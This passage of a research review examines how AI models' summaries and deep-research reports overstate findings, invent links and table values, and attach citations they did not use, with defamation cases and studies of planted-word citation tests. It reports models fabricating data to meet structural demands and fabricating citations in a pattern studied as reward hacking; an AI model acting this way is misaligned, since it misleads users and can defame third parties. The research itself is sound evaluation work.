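Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more common in every model that received all three prompts, except Claude. Overall, it roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest an analogy with people who think of a pink elephant after being told not to, though they say this remains untested. The instruction also never explained what counts as an inaccuracy. If a model treats "did not increase" and "does not increase" as equivalent, asking for accuracy won't make it keep the past tense. That might explain why the instruction didn't help, but not why it made broad conclusions more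 likely.

The measure concerns wording, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified. Most readers would accept the coffee sentence. The dulaglutide sentence is more serious because a doctor might rely on the word "safe", yet both count equally. Scientists write this way too: by the same measure, 108 of the 200 abstracts in the study contained a broad conclusion. (The guidelines that stretched the CAST result to propafenone were a human example with larger consequences.)

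But the models did go further than careful human summarizers. Peters and Chin-Yee also examined summaries of 100 medical articles by the expert writers of NEJM Journal Watch, and these were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so these rates don't describe current assistants. Most of the newer models did worse than the older ones, though, so there is little reason to assume that greater capability alone fixes the problem.

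### Links that no source makes

In one of the worst errors in the TikTok study, ChatGPT falsely explained a possible ban as American lawmakers' response in kind to Chinese policy. The document it cited did not say this. Like the guess about why swimmers joined Seaview, the explanation connects two things that may each be real.

Developers noticed this problem in early systems for writing long articles, such as STORM, which Shao and colleagues described in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles from Scratch with Large Language Models* (2024). They examined sentences that the cited pages did not support and found that "improper inferential linking" was a recurring fault. Experienced Wikipedia editors who reviewed the drafts also complained that STORM associated unrelated facts, a fault that an editor trained on the rule about A, B and C would look for. They added that its articles picked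 up the bias of the web pages behind them. STORM used models that are now obsolete, so its error rates are of historical interest only.

An assistant can harm a person or company by wrongly linking them to events that involved someone else. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed an unusual number of cancelled contracts. According to Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong*, former customers explained that they had seen in Google searches that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued the company. The false statement appeared in an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google places above its search results. The pages cited in the summary mentioned lawsuits in the solar industry, but Wolf River was not a defendant in them, according to Today's General Counsel's *Lawsuit Tests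 Defamation Law's Application to AI Hallucinations*. Wolf River sued Google for defamation in a Minnesota district court (Wolf River Electric, *Summons*, 2025).

In a similar case in Illinois, James Keene, an author whose story Apple TV dramatized in *Black Bird*, alleges that in May 2025 a Google AI Overview described him as serving a life sentence without parole, "according to Wikipedia". In his complaint, he says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), in September 2026 a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, alleging further false statements up to late September. No court has yet decided whether his allegations are true.

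### Tables with empty cells

Suppose the user with the two documents about swimming pools asks for a table of the town's pools, with a column for opening years. Neither document gives those years. An accurate table would leave the column blank, which looks like a failure to do the job, while a model that fills in 1936 appears to have followed the instructions.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) observed something like this in *DeepSynth-Eval*, where they asked models to write surveys of research fields. They built 96 tasks from published survey articles. For each task, they gave the model material from the papers cited in the original survey, a general request and some specific demands about structure. A demand might be to sort methods into three given categories, or to make a table of datasets with each one's size and the source of its questions and answers. A second model then checked the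 result against a list of about 200 items, scoring each item 1 if correct, 0 if missing and −1 if wrong.

When models wrote the whole survey in one pass, the low scorers mostly wrote too little and left items out. But when they tried to meet the demands for categories and comparisons, they also more often introduced claims that the papers did not support. Zhang and colleagues noticed this pattern when reading the output but give no rate for it. It may not apply to stronger models, since GPT-5.2, the best of the four models tested this way, scored higher on the structural demands (36.1 per cent) than on general content (26.4 per cent).

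The one-pass method may have encouraged invention, because it gave the models only summaries of the papers. If a summary omitted the size of a dataset, the model had to leave the cell blank or supply a number from elsewhere. Under a second method, the model planned the survey, chose which papers to read in full for each section, and wrote one section at a time. Precision, the accuracy of the included items, rose from 85.5 to 95.3 per cent for GPT-5.2 and from 69.5 to 90.1 per cent for Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model.

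In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined the complete records of 100 runs by each of two deep research agents, assistants that run many searches, read the results and write a long cited report. They looked for "synthesis hallucination", in which an agent lacks enough evidence but writes weakly supported material anyway. They say this commonly happens when the agent is trying to meet complex structural requirements and fills the gaps with what the model learned in training.

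Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, did this in 25 runs, and Step Deep Research, running on Step-3.5-Flash, did it in 80. Open Deep Research more often drifted away from what the user had asked for, in 51 runs compared with 7 for Step Deep Research. Yu and colleagues conclude that Step Deep Research tries to fulfil the required structure even when it has to fabricate data. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the agents differ in both design and model. GPT-5 was also the judge, so it was partly assessing its own work.

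A user can reduce the pressure by stating that blank cells are acceptable. That seems a sensible precaution, though neither study tested it.

### How often deep research citations fail

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked the citations in deep research reports by fetching the cited pages. They gave 14 models a web search tool and 130 research questions. Software split each report into sentences and matched each sentence with its links. The researchers checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the sentence's topic, and whether the page supported the sentence's facts. A language model made the last two judgments. A sentence failed the factual check if the page contradicted it, if the page did not contain the information, or if the model's verdict was uncertain.

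| Model | Link works (%) | Page is relevant (%) | Page supports the facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| OSS-120B | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

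A reader who clicks a few links to check that they lead to relevant pages will learn very little about whether the report is accurate. GPT-5.4's links almost always worked and nearly always led to relevant pages, but fewer than half of its citations supported the facts attached to them. Newer models were not reliably better, as the two versions of Claude Opus show.

Onweller and colleagues then varied how much searching two of the models could do. They capped the number of tool calls, meaning requests to the search tool, at seven levels between 2 and 150. These are the percentages of citations that supported the facts at five of those levels:

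| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

The average fall was 42 percentage points. Over the same range, at least 92 per cent of links worked and at least 92 per cent of pages were relevant. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, in which the models keep finding suitable pages but lose track of which page contains which fact as the pages accumulate.

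That may well be right, but the scoring could account for some of the fall. The method checks a sentence against each of its citations separately, so a sound conclusion that needs two sources, such as the April closure, would probably fail both checks, much as it would lose points at TREC. If deeper research leads a model to draw more of these conclusions, its score will drop even if they are all sound. The software also assumes that a citation at the end of a passage covers all the uncited sentences before it, so a writer's own concluding remarks can count as errors. A report based on two tool calls presumably contains few citations, which makes the high starting scores less certain. The study doesn't measure how much these factors matter, but Claude's score fell much less under the same method.

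### Where the errors enter

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors back through three open-source deep research systems. Like Anthropic's research system, each divides the work among several models or copies of one model. Searchers collect and condense pages, researchers turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. One system, MS-Agent, also has a reporter that writes the chapters. Hirsch and colleagues compare the process to a game of telephone because each writer relies on what the previous one passed on.

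The study checks each writer only against its own inputs. If a searcher invents a figure and the researcher copies it accurately, the researcher has done nothing wrong. A sentence can fail in four ways. It can lack full support in the writer's inputs, which the study calls hallucination. It can also depend on input that had no citation, have no citation itself although its input did, or carry only some of the citations it needs. Using 20 research questions, the study traced each faulty sentence in a final report backwards from the orchestrator until it reached a writer that had made one of these mistakes.

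| System | Sentences supported by their citations (%) | Traced errors that were hallucinations (%) | Where the traced errors began |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7 | about 31 | Orchestrator 84.7%, researcher 14.8% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5 | about 11 | Orchestrator 52.6%, reporter 47.4% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1 | 95 | Orchestrator 100% |

The first column alone is misleading about MS-Agent. More than 70 per cent of its sentences failed, but mostly because of citation problems, such as citing the reporter's internal notes, which readers cannot open. If the traced errors are typical of all the errors, about 13 per cent of AI-Q's sentences that needed a citation contained unsupported material, compared with 8 per cent for MS-Agent and 88 per cent for TrajectoryKit. On that estimate, MS-Agent invented less than AI-Q, even though its citation score was half as high. TrajectoryKit's usual fault was much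 worse. Its orchestrator attached made-up, precise statistics to sources that did not contain them.

The orchestrator gets a large share of the blame partly because the method checks it first and stops at the first mistake. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops the claim's citation, only the orchestrator is blamed. When Hirsch and colleagues tested each writer separately, AI-Q's orchestrator made mistakes in 31 per cent of its sentences and its researcher in 71 per cent. Many of the researcher's mistakes presumably never reached a final report, or reached it in sentences where the orchestrator had also made a mistake.

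Those separate tests also show that combining documents is much harder than condensing one. MS-Agent's searcher, which summarized one page at a time, made mistakes in 0.9 per cent of its sentences, compared with 62 per cent for AI-Q's, which summarized all the pages returned by a search together. The searchers also used different models, which complicates the comparison. TrajectoryKit's searcher, which used a small open model, made mistakes in 14.9 per cent of its sentences even though it also worked on one page at a time.

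Hirsch and colleagues replaced the researchers' notes in AI-Q with short extracts from the original pages, so that the orchestrator would rely on fewer paraphrases. On 50 questions, the share of sentences supported by their citations rose from 64.5 to 69.7 per cent, and citation precision from 87.6 to 94.1 per cent. The gain in supported sentences is not much larger than the roughly four-point standard error of either figure, so it is encouraging but far from certain.

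### Why published rates differ so much

Suppose an assistant writes four sentences about the pools. It first states that Harbour Street closed on 3 March, citing the council report, and then that Mill Lane stayed shut throughout April, citing the newspaper. It concludes that the town had no public pool open in April, citing both. Finally, it says that swimmers joined Seaview because the public pools were shut, citing the newspaper again. Only the last sentence goes beyond the documents, but the failure rate can range from 0 to 100 per cent depending on how it is measured.

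| Unit scored | Failures in this answer | Published failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| The whole answer | 1 of 1 (100%) | Hagar and colleagues: 13 to 40% |
| Each sentence with all its citations | 1 of 4 (25%) | Hirsch and colleagues: 41 to 93% |
| Each sentence with each citation separately | 3 of 5 (60%) | Onweller and colleagues: 23 to 76% |
| Each web address | 0 of 2 (0%) | 3 to 13% |

The last range comes from *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026), which counted a web address as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. The rate was 10.7 per cent for two deep research agents and 4.8 per cent for eight models with ordinary web search. Most of that difference came from Google's agent, which had a rate of 13.3 per cent, compared with 3.5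 per cent for OpenAI's. These figures are a minimum for citation failure, because a page can exist without supporting the sentence that cites it.

Length matters most when the error rate is measured per answer. If each sentence has a 1 per cent chance of containing an unsupported claim, and the chances are independent, a report of 100 sentences has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one, compared with 5 per cent for an answer of five sentences. Two systems with the same error rate per sentence can therefore have very different rates per answer if one writes longer reports. In practice errors tend to cluster, as they did in Gemini's answers about TikTok, which makes the effect of length smaller.

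The judge also affects the result, as the TREC comparison of GPT-4o with human judges showed. Hirsch and colleagues' automatic method matched human verdicts on 76 per cent of 50 sentences, so a difference of a few points between two systems may mean little. Onweller and colleagues told their judge to fail any citation it was uncertain about, which raises the failure rate when pages are long or ambiguous.

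The tasks differ just as much. The newsroom tools received a fixed set of documents on one subject, but a deep research agent has to find its own pages and can make mistakes before it starts writing. Results vary widely even within deep research. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, quote another evaluation, DeepTRACE, in which citation accuracy ranged from 40 to 80 per cent across systems.

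How often assistants go beyond their sources also depends on the model. With the same questions, search tool and judge, Claude Opus 4.5's citations supported the facts about twice as often as GPT-5 Mini's. All the models in these studies now have more capable successors, so even rates published in mid-2026 are a poor guide to how the best assistants perform today.

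## Whether the cited source produced the answer

A cited document can fully support an answer even if the assistant didn't use it to produce that answer. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the assistant has two documents, one saying that Berlin is the capital and the other saying that Berlin has the best nightlife. The assistant answers "Berlin" and cites the first. It may have read the answer there, or known it from training and then attached a document that agreed. The answer and citation are the same either way, so checking whether the document supports the answer can't show which happened.

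### Correctness and faithfulness

The Berlin example comes from Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024). *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* uses the term post-rationalization for producing a statement first and then attaching a source that appears to fit it. Sometimes the citation is visibly wrong, as when the assistant cites the nightlife document just because it contains the word "Berlin", but when the assistant picks the right document, the citation shows no sign of post-rationalization.

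Under their definition, a citation linking a statement *s* to a document *a* is faithful if it meets three conditions:

- *a* is one of the documents the system retrieved;
- *a* supports *s*;
- *a* had a causal effect on the model's producing *s*.

A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, which benchmarks such as ALCE already score. To be faithful, the citation must also point to a document the model actually relied on to produce the statement, and readers cannot tell this from the answer alone. Wallat and colleagues therefore suggest checking how the model responds when the documents change. If someone alters the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should change its statement or rely on something else. If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

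The causal condition is also imprecise, because the definition doesn't specify how much a document must influence the answer. A model that already knows the capital of Germany and also reads it in a document would have said "Berlin" without the document, but the document may still have contributed. Wallat and colleagues admit that the definition is somewhat abstract.

### Planting words in another passage

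Their experiment tests whether irrelevant additions can attract citations. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents, and Natural Questions, a set of real user questions that Wikipedia can answer. The procedure had four steps:

1. The model answered a question from five short Wikipedia passages and marked which passages supported each phrase.
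2. The researchers took one of those phrases, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to a passage that the model had not cited for it.
3. The model answered the same question again, with the altered passage among its documents.
4. The researchers checked whether it now cited the altered passage for that phrase.

A stray "Emperor penguin" at the end of a passage provides no evidence about penguins. Wallat and colleagues therefore assumed that a model citing such a passage was matching words rather than reporting where it had found the information.

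| Passage that received the phrase | Test cases | Model cited the altered passage |
|---|---|---|
| A random passage | 1,344 | 12% |
| One the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The model repeated the phrase in 63 to 70 per cent of its new answers. The 12 per cent for random passages is 116 out of the 936 answers that repeated it.

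Wallat and colleagues summarize this as up to 57 per cent of citations lacking faithfulness, a broader claim than their experiment supports. The figure comes from passages they had altered to attract a citation, so it shows how easily a few words could mislead this model, not how many of its ordinary citations were post-rationalized. They tested one model on one set of questions in 2024, so the percentages are now of historical interest, though other researchers have kept using the method.

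### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

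They also added a control that the original experiment lacked. An altered passage might have received a citation without the planted words, so they ran the same context with those words removed and subtracted:

attributable rate = P(cite given planted) − P(cite given control)

Both terms are shares of the same set of claims. The results below are for two of their conditions. For uncited passages, they counted only citations attached to the sentence the planted words came from, but for passages already cited elsewhere, they counted a citation anywhere in the answer.

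| Dataset | Uncited passage: planted | Control | Difference (points) | Passage cited elsewhere: planted | Control | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +14.0 | 58 of 69 | 69 of 69 | −15.9 |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 0 of 319 | +9.1 | 97 of 123 | 123 of 123 | −21.1 |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 0 of 433 | +14.8 | 50 of 61 | 61 of 61 | −18.0 |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 0 of 864 | +2.9 | 558 of 623 | 623 of 623 | −10.4 |

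The control makes no difference for uncited passages. Removing the planted words restores the original context exactly, and the model always chose its most probable next token, so it wrote its original answer again. Khan and Bhuyan had picked the passage because that answer didn't cite it for the claim. The control rate must therefore be zero, and the planted words account for the whole raw rate.

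For passages that the original answer already cited for another sentence, the control rate is 100 per cent by selection. On Natural Questions, planting the words lowered the citation rate to 84 per cent, so that high raw rate is not evidence of widespread post-rationalization. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the right sentence, the control rate fell to almost zero and the rate attributable to planting was between 10.6 and 19.7 per cent. Wallat and colleagues looked for citations attached to the planted phrase, so citations attached to other sentences may have had little effect on their 55 per cent figure, but they had no control to confirm that.

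In the random condition, Khan and Bhuyan replaced a passage with one from a different question. Without planted words, the models cited the replacement in only 17 of 7,625 cases, so it rarely attracted citations by itself.

The fall from 57 per cent to 14 on Natural Questions doesn't show that models have become more faithful, because the two studies used models of different size and training and scored them differently. Command R+ could attach several passages to one phrase, so it could cite the altered passage and keep the original citation. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage could be cited only in place of the original. They also counted every claim, while Wallat and colleagues considered only answers in which the phrase reappeared. Even with nothing planted, the four chosen words appeared in 60 to 74 per cent of answers, so finding them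 after planting is little evidence that the planting had an effect.

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. Strictly, that is the share of citations that four planted words could move. The model might have taken Ledger's name from the right passage the first time and been misled only the second time. Conversely, the test would miss an unfaithful citation if the model answered from memory, chose a suitable passage by its meaning, and kept citing it despite words planted elsewhere.

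They acknowledge that the model may instead have been following the prompt when it cited the altered passage. The prompt told it to answer using only the numbered passages, and after the planting, the altered passage did contain the words of the claim. They haven't checked by hand how often this explanation fits. It doesn't fit the Ledger case well, since the planted fragment breaks off before it says whom he plays.

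### Rewarding correct answers

Developers increasingly train search assistants by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which software rewards the model when its final answer matches a reference answer. Khan and Bhuyan tested three such assistants, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. If learning to answer correctly also taught a model to cite what it used, the attributable rate should have fallen.

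Training did not significantly lower the rate on any of the four datasets. On Natural Questions, the original model's rate was 14.0 per cent, and the three trained models had rates of 12.8, 14.1 and 14.7. Across the four datasets, the rates for Search-R1 and ReSearch ranged from 1.6 points below the original's to 4.3 points above it, and none of these differences was statistically significant. R-Search did worse than the original on all four, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth, where its rate was 5.9 per cent and the original's was 2.9.

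The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, so it may have missed a smaller improvement. On RAGTruth, the rate started at only 2.9 per cent, so it could not have fallen by seven points. Every model received five fixed passages, although the trained models had learned to run their own searches. The study also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of any further training on search tasks.

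The result is still unsurprising, because the rewards did not depend on the citations, so a model that found the right answer but cited the wrong passage was not penalized. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding a penalty during training whenever planted words influence a citation. That would teach a model to resist planted words, but it might not make the model cite the passage it used.

### Changing the fact in the documents

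Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the definition's other implication, that altering the relevant fact should alter the answer. They took a number, usually a date, that appeared in both an answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false value, and asked the question again. They classified the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original.

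For example, when passages about the film *Smokey and the Bandit* were changed to give its year as 1952, the model still wrote 1977 and cited three of them. In another case, it wrote that Apple released the first iPhone in 1967, as the altered passages said. That citation is faithful even though the date is wrong, because the model took the date from the passages.

Among five sizes of Qwen2.5, the share of claims that came from memory ranged from 1.2 per cent for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3 per cent for the largest (14 billion). Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, 15.7 per cent. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters attached citations to 89 to 100 per cent of their claims from memory, about as often as to claims from the passages, so a citation did not indicate where a claim had come from.

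An early version of the test roughly doubled the rates because it changed the text of each passage but not its title. A passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the date as 2029, and a model that answered 2016 might have taken that date from the title. Correcting this lowered the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 18.7 to 8.2 per cent.

The rate also depends on how implausible the false value is. For the same model, it was 4.6 per cent when the new date was two to five years off and 16.3 per cent when it was more than a century off. Rejecting an impossible date is good judgement, and the model may have read the passage carefully before doing so. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model did better still by giving both the altered value and the value it judged correct, and warning that the source looked wrong.

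In the same study, the 7-billion-parameter model could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims. When the passages contained a false value, the model gave that value for 191 of the 220. So an assistant may take an answer from a document even when it could have answered correctly without it. Deleting the passage doesn't settle whether the answer came from it, because the model may then produce the same answer from memory or from another passage.

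Abbas and colleagues argue that checking whether a source supports an answer can't detect post-rationalization, because a model working from memory picks a source that agrees with its answer. This must be right in ordinary use, since a passage that supports an answer does so wherever the answer came from. But their experiment is weak evidence for the argument. After the editing, none of the passages cited for claims from memory contained the value in the claim, so a good checker should have rejected those citations. The four small entailment models they tried did little better than chance, but a stronger model would probably detect a mismatch such as 1977 versus 1952.

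### Inside a model that cites

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it decided whether to add a citation. They gave it simple questions with one document each. In one run the document was relevant, for instance "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and in the other it was an unrelated sentence of the same form. Their instructions told the model to cite the document only if it had used it.

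They then used activation patching, which copies some of the model's internal values from one run into the other to see what changes. They measured the model's preference for an opening square bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop, which ends the sentence. The effect of each patch is

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where "clean" is the preference with the relevant document and "corrupted" the preference with the unrelated one. If these are 6 and −2, and copying one component's values raises the preference from −2 to 2, the score is 4/8, or 0.5. That component has restored half the difference.

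Many components contributed to citing, and no single one controlled it. Disrupting one could remove more than 60 per cent of the effect, but restoring one rarely brought all of it back. Citing depended heavily on matching names between the question and the document. The question contains "Uganda" in both runs, but the model's internal values at that word depend on whether "Uganda" also appears in the document. Copying those values from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation.

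Van Dort and Heuss found that the model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the main drivers of citing, though one might expect it to be central if citing depended on having used the document. They also restored over 90 per cent of missing citations by strengthening the relevant components by 20 per cent, with a negligible effect on whether the answers were correct.

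This fits the planting experiments, in which a few matching words could trigger a citation. It doesn't show that the model didn't use the document, since matching "Uganda" could also be how the model finds the passage it answers from. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't say how far answering and citing overlap. They also studied only one small model, with one document at a time.

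### A rule that a later search can satisfy

Human editors are also tempted to cite sources they haven't used. Wikipedia's citing sources guideline includes the instruction "say where you read it". An editor who knows Smith's book only because Jones cites it should write "Smith, cited in Jones". The rule concerns what the editor read, much as faithfulness concerns what the model used to produce its answer.

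Wikipedia's verifiability policy encourages editors to add a citation when they find an unsourced statement they think is verifiable. The original writer may have relied on memory or on something a friend said. Once somebody finds a reliable source that supports the statement, it no longer matters where the writer got it.

A rule that every claim in an assistant's answer must carry a citation only requires the assistant to find a source that agrees with each claim. The assistant can still write claims from memory, and some systems are designed to add citations after writing the answer. Suppose an assistant remembers that the Harbour Street pool opened in 1936, searches for confirmation and finds a local history page that gives the date. The user is better off than with an uncited date, but the date still came from the assistant's memory.

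How well this protects against error depends on whether an assistant could also find a source for a false claim. It might well find none for an invented opening date for a small pool. It would easily have found one for the false sentence about the Haymarket trial, because books repeated that account for a century. An assistant that starts with the guess that swimmers joined Seaview because the public pools were shut could likewise search until it finds someone who shares the guess.

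Demanding citations can make matters worse if nobody checks them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) found that post-trained models, which have had the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, fabricated more citations when the prompt asked for sources. An automatic evaluator that saw only surface features of the citations preferred these models' output 86 per cent of the time, because it rewarded quantity. Naboulsi doesn't claim to have proved that such rewards cause the fabrication, since proving it would require changing the reward during training.

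### When correctness is enough

Someone who wants to know when Harbour Street closed, however, can open the council report and find the date. Whether the model took the date from the report or from its training data makes no difference to that person, provided the report is reliable and gives the same date as the answer.

In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish corroborative attribution, which identifies a source that supports an output, from contributive attribution, which identifies a source that influenced it. They define contributive attribution for training data, but the distinction applies equally to retrieved documents. For answering questions and checking facts, they recommend only corroborative attribution. A source found after the answer is written can be useful extra evidence if the model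 didn't learn the claim from that source in training, though users can rarely tell whether it did.

The reply is weaker when the sources disagree. Suppose the council reported that Harbour Street reopened in May and later corrected the date to June, but the assistant remembers May. It could cite the original report because that report agrees with the date it remembers. The citation would be correct, but a user who opened the link would see only the May date and would not learn of the correction the assistant passed over.

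Checking whether citations are correct also fails when someone needs to predict how the assistant will behave after a document changes. A company might test an assistant on its refund policy and find every citation correct, even though the model is repeating terms it learned in training. When the company changes the policy, the assistant may keep giving the old terms while citing the new document. A new check would catch the error, but the company couldn't have predicted it from the earlier perfect score.

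Checking that an answer is correct also doesn't show who deserves credit for it. Worledge and colleagues list compensating authors among the uses that require contributive attribution, because payment should depend on whose work influenced the output. Visible citations are a poor substitute because a page's formatting can affect how often it is cited. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) took searches by an assistant running on GPT-5.4 and selected 113 pairs of pages that supported the same fact. They replayed each search with one page rewritten either as plain prose or with headings and lists. The structured version received about 0.5 more citations per answer on average.

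In one pair, both pages gave the same rule about how long a passport must remain valid. One page received no citations when written as prose and three or four when rewritten as structured text, while the other was cited every time. Chance also affected the citations, since 15 per cent of the decisions about whether to cite a page changed when the assistant answered again from identical material. Selvam and Ghosh measured which pages were cited, not which ones the model relied on, but an author paid according to those citations would have reason to complain.

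The reply fails most clearly when a citation is supposed to explain a decision. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, asked seven open models to decide legal questions and name the authority behind each verdict. The models named the correct one in 66.7 to 100 per cent of their answers. The researchers then replaced the authority with an unrelated one but kept the facts the same. On questions about European human rights cases and US Supreme Court opinions, the verdict changed only 30.0 to 76.7 per cent of the time. On questions about what earlier US cases had decided, it changed at most 21.7 per cent of the time.

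A model can be right to keep its verdict when the cited authority changes. Two legal provisions can lead to the same result, and in the questions about earlier cases the researchers replaced only the case's name, so a model that read the surrounding text properly might correctly give the same answer. But someone challenging a verdict needs to know whether it depended on the cited authority. If the model would have reached the same verdict under an unrelated provision, proving that the cited one doesn't apply may change only the citation.

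## What quoting, paraphrasing and inferring each gain and cost

A developer who wants an assistant to rely on its sources must also decide how far its answers may depart from the sources' wording. In the swimming pool example, the assistant could quote the two documents, reword them, or conclude that the town had no public pool open in April. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) had people rate answers of each kind to the same questions. The study used GPT-4 and Gemini as it was in August and September 2024. Today's models are far better, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with them.

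### Five kinds of answer

Their definitions compare each sentence of an answer, *u*, with *Q*, the set of quotes cited for it. *Q* ⇒ *u* means the quotes entail the sentence. *Q* ⇔ *u* means the quotes and the sentence entail each other, so they carry the same information.

| Kind of answer | Relation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | *u* is itself a single quote | The council report's sentence, shown as it stands |
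| Quotation | *Q* ⇔ *u*, and *u* contains every quote word for word | Harbour Street "closed on 3 March for roof repairs and reopened on 20 May". |
| Paraphrase | *Q* ⇔ *u* | Harbour Street shut on 3 March to have its roof repaired and opened again on 20 May. |
| Entailed | *Q* ⇒ *u* | In April the town had no public pool open. |
| Abstractive | *Q* ⇒ the cited part of *u* | In April the town had no public pool open, and Harbour Street dates from 1936. |

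A paraphrase may change every word, but it must still entail the quotes, so it may not leave anything out. An entailed answer may omit details, combine quotes and draw conclusions, as long as it adds nothing. The April sentence is entailed but is not a paraphrase, because it omits why Harbour Street closed. An abstractive answer may also include claims with no citation, such as the 1936 date.

### How the experiment worked

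Worledge and colleagues used 480 questions of four types: real Google searches, similar searches that asked for an explanation suitable for a third-grader, questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and requests for medical advice. For each question they assembled source passages of about 1,000 characters, which served as the extracts. GPT-4 then answered each question ten times using word-for-word quotes from the passages, and the researchers kept the answer with the fewest words outside quotation marks. On average, 82 per cent of the words were quoted.

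GPT-4 then rewrote the quotation answer as a paraphrase, an entailed answer and an abstractive answer. It was no longer given the passages, so all three versions started from the same quotes. Two other systems brought the total to seven. In one, GPT-4 answered without sources, and software that included Google's Vertex service then found sources to cite. The other was Gemini, with citations from its "Double-check response" feature.

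The researchers recruited 31 raters online, after a screening test, and trained them to apply the "according to" test. They recorded five measures:

- fluency, from 1 to 3;
- perceived usefulness, from 1 to 3, which meant how far an answer seemed to address the question concisely and in a suitable style;
- citation precision, here the share of citations that support at least one claim in their sentence;
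- citation coverage, or the share of fully supported sentences;
- checking time, which was how long a rater took to decide whether a sentence's citations fully supported it, relative to the same rater's average for quotation answers.

No rater checked citations for the same question in two versions, because having seen the sources before would have made the second check faster.

### Usefulness, support and checking time

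Between the most extractive and the most abstractive answers, perceived usefulness rose by as much as 200 per cent, citation coverage fell by as much as half, and checking a sentence took up to three times as long. The 200 per cent figure can't be quite right, because usefulness was rated from 1 to 3, and a rise that large would require every extractive answer to get the lowest mark and every abstractive answer the highest. It probably means that the ratings roughly doubled.

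The other two figures describe GPT-4 answering from memory with citations added afterwards, which is a long way from drawing a conclusion from two quotes. The researchers' counts of unsupported sentences give a more detailed picture:

| Kind of answer | Average length (words) | Fully supported sentences (%) | Citations per cited sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract | 236 | (is its own source) | (is its own source) |
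| Quotation | 57 | 90 | 1.2 |
| Paraphrase | 60 | 89 | 1.3 |
| Entailed | 33 | 85 | 1.9 |
| Abstractive | 38 | 76 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4, cited afterwards | 34 | 43 | 3.1 |
| Gemini | 48 | 17 | 1.0 |

Moving from quotation to entailed answers lowered coverage by only about five points. It fell by another nine when GPT-4 could add material, and collapsed when the answer did not start from sources. (Gemini's figure is 15 per cent if only sentences that need a citation count. Most of its failures were sentences with no citation.)

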